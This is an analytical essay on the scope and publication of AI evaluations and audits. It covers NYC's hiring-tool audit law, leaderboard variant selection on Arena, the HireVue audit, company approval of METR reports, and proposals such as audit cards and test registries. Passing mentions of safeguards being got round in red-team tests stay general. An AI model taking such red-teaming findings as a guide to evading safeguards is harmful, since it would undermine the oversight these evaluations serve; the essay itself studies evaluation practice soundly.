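The downward trend within developers' reports is harder to explain away. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting on bias has been uneven, though, and its average score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

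Only 8% of developers' reports covered the labour of data workers and moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing on it either. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they can't work out how many people labelled its training data, or what those people earned, unless the developer discloses this information.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies focus on toxic output because it fits how they already manage risks to their reputation, which bias threatens less. A third said companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Other gaps exist because nobody has reliable methods for measuring effects on privacy or labour. Ten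 interviews are too few to establish how common each reason is, but the decline in environmental reporting suggests that a lack of methods isn't the main obstacle there.

Funders have reasons to favour risks that a single test can cover. A donor or government can pay for one test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the result is relevant everywhere the model is available. Hiring discrimination depends much more on the employer, the job and the applicants, so a funder may need to pay for many audits and may get less attention for each one.

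### The case for concentrating on catastrophes

People who want evaluators to concentrate on catastrophic risks can point to the scale of the harm. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people means 1,000 deaths on average. A rejected job applicant can sue, and the employer can correct the tool, but nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe or learn from it in time. Tests for dangerous capabilities also often need unreleased models and specialist staff. If only a few organisations can do this work, it makes sense for them to leave bias to the many academics who already study it from outside.

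This argument's main weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities, and a small change in a guess of 1 in 10,000 can reverse the ranking. Lawsuits are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. Applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, let alone that it rejected others like them more often, and they need an evaluation to get the evidence.

However, the conflict may be smaller than it looks. A biologist who tests models for weapons risks would not otherwise be auditing hiring software, and a developer can report its energy use without taking an evaluator's time. The priority given to catastrophes therefore justifies how an organisation such as SecureBio spends its time, but not a developer's silence about facts only it knows.

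Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations by UK AISI, METR and Apollo because these mostly concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. Their study describes neglect within social impact evaluation, but it doesn't compare social with catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether the overall balance is right.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers hiring tools, shows how much depends on scope. It defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) that since July 2023 employers have had to complete an audit within the year before they use a covered tool, and tell candidates that they use it. Employers must also publish a summary of the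 audit.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations such as Black women. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
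| Asian | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black | 50 | 19 | 38% | 0.76 |

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio for Black applicants is below 0.8, but selecting one more of them would have raised it to exactly 0.8. A standard test of statistical significance gives a value of about 1.5, short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Someone who wanted to know whether the tool is unfair would collect more data.

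The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though the employer might well be breaking federal law. Publishing the results was meant to let applicants avoid unfair tools and embarrass employers into choosing better ones. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

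#### Who the audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier study of 13 reports had found that 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a report contains about 30 ratios on average, and one low ratio puts the whole audit in the 53%.

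The law covers only sex and race, so an audit need not examine disability, age or pregnancy. Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. A published ratio of 0.85 is therefore imprecise, because the true ratio could be anywhere in a wide range.

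For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, this measure may be almost irrelevant, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The law allows invented test data when there isn't enough historical data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Its calculations could be correct and still show nothing about how the tool treats people.

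Despite these gaps, one audit based only on test data marked all its results green, for "clear". Another auditor reported whether tools had "passed" its own standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of a tool failing them. Because the law sets no pass mark, auditors and vendors can set their own.

#### Who decides whether the law applies

An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools fit this description. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gives it more weight would have to publish an audit. *New York Lawmakers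 Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them if they ensure that human managers play the predominant role.

Two months after New York City's AI audit law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students later checked the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

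The 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have good grounds for thinking theirs is exempt, and some may have published the audit where the students didn't find it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers stopped using the tools. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

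An employer might also prefer not to know what an audit would find. The city's fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to reduce the tool's official role so that no audit is required.

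The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how DCWP handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that performs these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has committed to adopting most of the recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it won't require them to cover disability or change the calculation.

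#### Averages that hide the problem

The city's guidance lets a software vendor combine data from many employers in one audit, which can hide serious problems. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while a second employer's version selects 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. The impact ratio at each employer is 0.5, but the combined data show 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women selected, for a perfect ratio of 1.

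*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this. It analyzes records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was both below 0.8 and statistically significant. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

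These figures don't show how many violations occurred, because the data end in 2022, before the city's law took effect, most applicants didn't state their race, and many lived outside the United States. But the comparison shows that an auditor can reach the opposite conclusion by calculating a ratio at a different level. In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid unequal impact. The researchers may have been right about those models, but applicants need to know what happened when employers used the models.

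Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that no audit of a single employer could detect. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, the software rejected 4% every time, more than chance would produce. Each employer's tool might look acceptable on its own, even though some people lost most of their options because so many employers used the same vendor.

### How industry shapes the criteria

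Industry lobbying helped narrow the scope of New York's law. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments submitted while the city was writing its rules, which found that lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool and the omission of disability, pregnancy and age. Companies were entitled to comment, and a broad definition might have covered ordinary spreadsheets. But job applicants had less reason to follow a technical consultation, since most had never heard of the tools.

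Technical standards are even less visible than city rules. The EU's AI Act, which treats most hiring tools as high-risk, states many requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies are writing the details, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The committee that writes the standard can therefore decide, in practice, what counts as a pass. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the standards were late.

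Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members of the responsible committee, JTC 21, came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. The group has an obvious point of view, and not all consultants represent industry. The count also doesn't measure influence, because national standards bodies hold the formal votes. But the work takes years and is mostly unpaid, so an organisation that can assign full-time staff to it will have more say than a charity that sends someone when it can.

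Companies can shape a rule even after it becomes law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for when regulated firms' own practices come to define compliance. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work in 1964 but didn't specify what a fair employer had to do. Employers set up grievance procedures and equal opportunity policies, and judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

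In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout or when the case turned on something they couldn't observe directly. The kinds of cases that reach court also change over 35 years, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

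AI seems vulnerable to the same process. Judges can't see how a model behaves in general, so they may look for a familiar test or certificate. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of the thresholds in that framework. This at least holds companies to their public promises, but if regulators and courts come to regard what these frameworks usually contain as adequate care, the companies will have set their own standard.

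AI companies answer that good standards require their knowledge. Their engineers know which tests are feasible and which results are artefacts of the software setup. A committee without them might demand a measurement that nobody can make, or one that companies can easily game. This is a good reason to include engineers on the committee and to defer to them on many technical questions. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide whether a test should cover disabled applicants, or how much discrimination is acceptable, because they have no special expertise in those questions.

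The two kinds of question can't always be separated, since a harm that nobody can measure is hard to include in a standard. A committee can still record that it left out a harm because no adequate test exists, so that readers don't assume the harm is unimportant.

### A system's objective as well as its errors

An auditor usually checks how often a system makes mistakes at its assigned task, but the task itself can be the problem. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a working draft from the auditing organisation Eticas, describes an audit of a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children each month. The government presents the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family.

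The developers tested five possible targets and chose separation because the model could predict it best. But many abused or neglected children never enter a separation programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. A model that learns from past separations will direct caseworkers to children like those the agency already knows, and may miss the children who most need to be found.

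The reported accuracy made the system look better than it was, even at its assigned task. It scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. About 3 children in 1,000 are separated from their families, and the system detected 73% of them by flagging roughly the top 5% of scores. Among 100,000 children, it would therefore flag about 5,000, of whom about 219 would later be separated, and miss another 81 who would be. An ordinary audit could find these errors, but even a model without them would only predict which children are separated.

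Whether the model predicts what the government claims it predicts is a factual question, and auditors can test it without ruling on the political question of whether an elected government should score children at all. An auditor who leaves this test out can make a misleading claim look more credible.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also counted the published audits and assessments that outsiders or contractors had done of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

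Eticas makes its money from audits and is arguing for more of them. Its count may also have missed some work in local languages. Readers can't check its account of the child-welfare system, because the organisations that commissioned the audit never released the report and Eticas doesn't name the country. Even if the true number of audits were three times as high, most of the known systems would still have no published evaluation.

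The shortage also affects whose experience existing tests reflect. Most test sets are in English or a few other widely used languages. A farming chatbot in Kenya could pass every available test and still give confusing answers in the language its users speak. Government AI institutes won't fill this gap soon, since they mostly examine the most advanced models rather than the systems that allocate benefits or screen patients.

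### Who should set the scope

Having a public body decide isn't enough, even though it answers to everyone and not only to the developer. New York City set a narrow scope under pressure from industry, and it had power over employers but not over most of the vendors that build the tools.

A better law could avoid some of the city's mistakes without adding much burden. It could require ratios for each position as well as overall, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and let the regulator decide whether a tool is covered. It could also make employers who claim an exemption file a short explanation, so that a missing audit with no explanation on file would suggest noncompliance. A legislature can't foresee every harm, so the regulator would need the power to require tests for new ones, and should publish its reasons when it refuses to do so.

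Where no regulator exists, Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to set the testing requirements. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in international development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. A development bank could easily add that condition to its grant agreements, and could refuse to pay for a system whose target doesn't match its stated purpose. But a bank that has already spent millions on a project may not want to learn that it was a mistake. Funders' conditions also wouldn't cover systems that companies or governments pay for themselves.

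Affected groups should help choose which harms to test for, because they often know things the developers don't. Birhane and colleagues describe one audit in which researchers held workshops with front-line workers and families affected by child-welfare algorithms. Parents can explain that a family's earlier contact with an agency may reflect poverty or a neighbour's grudge, even if they can't be expected to check a model's statistics.

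People who represent the public on standards committees need money as well as seats. One volunteer among twenty paid specialists will struggle to read the documents, and the committee may use the volunteer's presence to claim public support. The EU already helps fund a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, though they don't have a vote. It can also be unclear whom a funded group can speak for, since a national disability charity may know little about the problems of deaf migrants. Rotating members and open calls for evidence would help, but would still leave some people out.

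Evaluators also need some freedom to investigate what they find. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers only questions the two have agreed on, so a team that noticed an unrelated danger would have to negotiate before studying it. A contract could instead reserve a share of the evaluator's time, perhaps a fifth, for subjects the evaluator chooses. In the invented Larkfield case, the company's staff worried about fraud but the laboratory tested only hacking. The laboratory had 20 days and could have spent four on fraud, too few for a firm conclusion but enough to find an obvious problem.

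Companies will worry about open-ended costs and about evaluators who go looking for embarrassing material. A fixed time limit caps the cost, and requiring evaluators to explain in writing why a new subject matters would discourage aimless searches. Four days is too short to study a subject such as discrimination properly, so this right can only supplement choosing sensible questions at the start.

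## What is published and what is left out

Even when evaluators choose sensible questions and answer them correctly, readers can form false beliefs if only some of the answers are published. Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has a laboratory test three versions of its model for hacking ability. The first two break into a few practice networks, and the third breaks into none. Larkfield publishes only the third result but sells the second version. It doesn't mention that the third version had its safety filters switched on and refused most of the tasks. The laboratory writes that it can't rule out a determined user getting round the filters, but Larkfield summarises this as "the laboratory found no successful attacks".

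Every statement that Larkfield published is true, and a reader who checks the method of the third test will find nothing wrong with it. The problem is in the tests, versions, conditions and caveats that Larkfield left out. Nobody has to intend to mislead readers for this to happen, since a press officer who shortens a ten-page report to two paragraphs will naturally cut the caveats first.

### The best of 27 chatbots

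Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people ask two unnamed AI models a question and vote for the better answer. Its operator, formerly LMArena, turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. Developers advertise high rankings, and journalists report them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores, and publish only the one they liked. It traced 27 private variants tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

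Testing many variants and publishing only the highest score raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true level plus some noise, because a limited number of people vote and some of them are easy or hard to please. If a developer tests one variant, the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. If it tests 27 and publishes the highest score, that score was probably raised by noise.

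For n equally good variants with independent, bell-shaped noise, the average excess of the best score over the true level is

σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The integral comes to 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 therefore scores about two standard deviations above its true level on average. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a limit of 10 would still leave about three quarters of it.

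Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for the AI developer Cohere, tested this by submitting two copies of the same Cohere model without telling the operator they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high. In a second trial, two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

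#### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It correctly notes that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really conflict. But a developer that can choose between two statistically indistinguishable scores will still publish the higher one.

LMArena has a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of it but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. LMArena objected that such numbers depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. If the 50 variants were equally good, an 11-point gain would imply noise of about 5 points,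 which is plausible with that many votes.

New votes reduce the excess in an inflated score because the earlier selection did not affect them. If a score is 21 points too high after 1,000 votes and the model then receives 2,000 more, the excess falls to about 7 points if the old votes still count. The excess disappears if the operator discards the old votes.

LMArena also said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Cohere competes on the leaderboard and had a reason to complain. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside LMArena and Meta knows how much Meta gained.

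In practice the variants are rarely equal, so the best of 27 will often be one that voters truly prefer. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers release better models. But developers may not release the version that voters prefer. In April 2025 LMArena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version that Meta had released for download.

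#### How much a reader can correct for

The two-standard-deviation figure assumes that the random errors in the variants' scores are independent. On a benchmark with fixed questions, variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the average gain by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Arena's errors are probably closer to independent, because different people judge each variant.

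Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined how hidden selection affects significance tests. In the scenarios they tried, a claim based on the best of 27 correlated variants had to meet the same threshold as one based on the best of 5 to 19 independent variants. Since outsiders know neither the number of hidden variants nor their correlation, they calculated how many variants a developer could have tried, at each level of correlation, before a published lead would no longer be significant. A reader can then judge whether the developer is likely to have tried more than that.

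This is useful, but it doesn't reveal how many variants the developer tested, and it doesn't cover the natural case of a developer using its scores to design the next variant. On the older leaderboard that Yang and Chen examined, 391 of 394 leads over the next model down were too small to support statistically, even before they allowed for hidden variants. Anyone who ignores small gaps in rank will avoid most of these problems.

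In a safety test, the developer would usually want a low score, so publishing only the lowest result would make a dangerous model look safer. The lowest of 27 results would be about two standard deviations too low, and there might be no new votes to correct it.

#### What changed

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, updated in April) extends the provisional mark to any model tested anonymously before release, but requires only "enough" new votes. A developer that wants a score listed before the model's public release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

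These rules deal fairly well with inflated scores and swapped versions. Arena has not adopted the main recommendation from Singh and colleagues, which was to permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. The latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Developers can't stop the test of a model that is already public. Arena also still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models, so a company that tests more variants gets more conversations to learn from.

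### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates from recorded interviews and games. Critics were accusing the software of bias, and in the spring of 2020 the company hired ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, to audit it.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made tests for people early in their careers, and leaves out the custom tests HireVue built for particular employers. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then helped HireVue rank their concerns and plan its responses. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data, though HireVue said it had not limited the auditors' access. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's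 word on whether it had made the planned changes.

The audit did some good. HireVue's software was passing about 5% of videos to a human reviewer, often because the answers were very short. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue changed the procedure, and the gap closed, according to the report.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had concluded that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). In ORCAA's report the sentence begins "The assessments", and ORCAA had explained that its findings applied only to the case it examined. With the company's name in brackets, a reader could easily take the sentence to cover everything HireVue sold. HireVue did mention early career candidates in the announcement but called them "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written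 that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

Anyone could download the report, but only after signing a legal agreement. *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021) reposted an article by Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the report and thought HireVue was misrepresenting it. Engler could not quote the relevant passages because he had agreed not to share the document. O'Neil, who had led the audit, told The Markup that she could not comment on it. Journalists could therefore quote HireVue's description of the audit, but not the report itself or O'Neil's view of it.

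The silence also left open a factual dispute that O'Neil could presumably have settled easily. Engler thought the report made clear that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations, but HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the results. ORCAA's report is also fairly generous to HireVue. Its first finding is the sentence HireVue quoted, and it praises the company for volunteering. Someone who read all eight pages would probably have formed a favourable view of HireVue, but would have known that the report concerned one product and rested partly on the company's assurances.

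### When a company approves the text

Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before publication. METR has accepted such reviews from OpenAI and told its readers about them.

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the public report. METR disclosed this in a "note on independence". The communications team's approval is more worrying than the legal team's because lawyers can check a report for secrets, whereas a communications team's job is to protect the company's image.

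Sato's published list of redactions covered the extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist", and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said the removals hadn't changed METR's tone either, and he thought the review was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as robust formal oversight.

This was much more than most evaluators disclose. Readers knew that OpenAI could have blocked the report and that METR stood by what remained, and they knew roughly what was missing. But the details of the checklist might have mattered, because readers who don't know exactly what assurances a company gave an evaluator can't tell how far the conclusions depend on them. A list of redactions also can't show anything METR might have decided not to write because it expected OpenAI to object.

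OpenAI kept the right of approval for at least several months. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, METR reviewed how the company had tested whether criminals could retrain it for dangerous purposes. METR's 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. When METR (2025) published an account of the review that October, it again disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post. The following month, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms.

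The terms have since improved, though unevenly. METR couldn't independently list redactions in the July pilot, though it had done so for GPT-5. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo rules out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Readers still have to check each report's terms to find out how much control the company had.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR's reports on GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 are labeled "Partnership", and its reports on two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are labeled "No company involvement". An evaluator who works without the company's involvement doesn't need its approval.

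### Audit cards

Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card", a structured account of the circumstances in which it took place. They based it on 25 earlier papers and interviews with experts. The card covers six features, and this is how they might apply to the original Larkfield example, in which a laboratory tested an old copy of the model on 60 hacking exercises:

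| Feature | What the card should contain | Larkfield's card |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | The laboratory's experience with network intrusion |
| What | The scope and purpose, and when the result will be out of date | Hacking only; out of date once the model has more training in programming |
| How | The procedure, and why the score is relevant to the risk | 60 exercises, and what counted as a break-in |
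| Access and resources | The kind of access, time, computing power and funding | A copy two months older than the one on sale, and 20 days |
| Integrity | How the evaluator was chosen and paid | Larkfield chose and hired the laboratory |
| Review | Independent checks, and a way to report errors | No independent check; Larkfield approved the text |

Throughout, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. For example, the laboratory might explain why it chose those 60 exercises, say it assumes attackers have tools like its own, and acknowledge that real networks are messier than the exercises.

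Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports against the card's nine items, and the average was 0.86 out of 2. Most reports partly justified their methods and acknowledged some limitations, but only 12 of the 20 stated any assumptions. Only three described the evaluators' background, and none specified what would make its findings obsolete. Standards also varied within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

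Outside evaluators scored only slightly higher than developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo and the government institutes average about 0.98, and the 13 by developers about 0.80. None of the seven got any points for integrity. All seven predate METR's notes on independence, so METR at least would probably score higher now.

A complete card would have made HireVue's announcement harder to misread, and Larkfield's customers would learn from one that the laboratory had tested an old model. But the card's six features cover only the test chosen for publication, so an accurate card for the best of 27 variants could omit the other 26. Staufer and colleagues also accept that small evaluators may not have time to complete cards, and that outsiders will struggle to verify their contents.

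### Registering and listing tests

Drug trials had the same problem with missing results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

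Researchers now have to register most drug trials in advance and state the main outcome they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, about when registration began, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed too, including the treatments available to the comparison groups, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But registration does let anyone who looks up a trial's entry see whether the researchers switched the main outcome.

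Before testing begins, an AI evaluator could likewise register the model version, the question, the tasks and the result that would cause concern. If the company wants to keep an unreleased model secret, the registry could seal the entry until the release. Evaluators often discover the most interesting behaviour by accident, so they should be free to depart from the plan as long as they report where they did. The paperwork is a more serious problem when an evaluator has only five days, so the form would have to be kept to one page.

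Registration works only if it covers every test that matters. A company could run 27 informal tests and register only the last one, so there is reason to require a list of all tests as well. It is hard to decide which tests belong on that list, because developers test their models constantly during training and a list of thousands of routine checks would help nobody. A workable rule might require a company to list every test by an outsider. For any test whose result the company publishes or cites in support of a release, the rule might also require it to list every version of the model it put through that test. Arena could publish the number of variants tested for its leaderboard, and their scores, after the release without revealing what each variant was. It already has the data, so it wouldn't have to rely on developers to count honestly.

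A duty to list tests could also discourage companies from testing. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers feared that an audit might find a problem the company couldn't fix, and that the company would then have "lost plausible deniability". A company that must disclose a bad result has even more reason not to look for one. Requiring certain tests would solve this for known risks, but not for risks nobody has thought to test for. It therefore makes sense to give exploratory work some protection, perhaps by letting companies report it a year late.

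### Secrets, redactions and replies

Some findings should stay secret. If an evaluator discovers a series of prompts that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing it would help the people the test was meant to stop. Companies also have legitimate secrets about how they build their models. Publishing long extracts from a model's reasoning could help a competitor imitate the model.

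In most cases an evaluator can withhold the dangerous detail and still publish the conclusion. For example, "Our testers got past the safeguards in 12 of 50 attempts" is useful to the public and gives an attacker little help. If the weakness is easy to find, the evaluator may need to delay publishing even that number. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and evaluators could do the same. But a company may never be able to fully prevent a model from being tricked, so the evaluator should be able to publish the general finding after the deadline even if the company hasn't fixed the problem.

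Redactions should be visible. A report could mark where text is missing, roughly how much, who asked for its removal and why, with the permitted reasons limited to a short list such as security and trade secrets. The evaluator should be free to state whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusion. Occasionally a mark would itself reveal sensitive information, for example by appearing under a heading that names a particular safeguard, and the evaluator could move it to a general note at the end. A company could still claim that embarrassing material is a trade secret, so someone outside the company needs to see the full text.

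A regulator could be that reader. The evaluator would send it the complete report and publish a summary, which the regulator would check for fairness. This would let a government act on findings that are too dangerous to publish. But the FDA had the complete results of all 74 antidepressant trials, and doctors still relied on a misleading selection in the journals. The regulator therefore needs a duty to correct a misleading summary. A government can also leave a report unpublished for reasons of its own, as the US government did with the results of an AI testing exercise it held in 2024.

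A company should still see a draft, because evaluators make mistakes and the company's engineers will often spot them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, sends each agency a draft and prints the agency's comments with the final report. The agency can't stop publication. An AI company could have two weeks to correct facts, request redactions on the permitted grounds and write a reply of any length. If it missed the deadline, the evaluator would publish anyway.

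Many more people will read the company's announcement than the report, so the contract also needs to cover what the company says about the evaluation. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, suggested legally requiring companies to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements. Such a requirement would have let Engler quote the passages he had in mind. An evaluator needs the right to publicly correct a company's description of the evaluation, so that someone in O'Neil's position could answer a journalist's question about her own audit.

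## Pressure to release, and results that lead to no action

Larkfield had fixed its release date before the laboratory began testing, and no rule obliged it to act on the result. These two problems reinforce each other. A hurried test produces uncertain findings, which a company can easily dismiss, and a company free to ignore findings has little reason to postpone a launch to get better ones.

Competition increases the pressure to rush. Suppose Larkfield and a rival would each earn $100 million from a new model if both tested for four weeks, but $90 million if both tested for one, because shorter testing leads to more accidents. If only one of them rushes, it wins customers and earns $130 million while the other earns $60 million. Each company earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn $90 million instead of $100 million. These invented figures leave out any harm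 to people who are not customers, which neither company has to pay for.

### How long evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but some testers had only days with its new o3 model. One of them said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," a remark that City AM repeated in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

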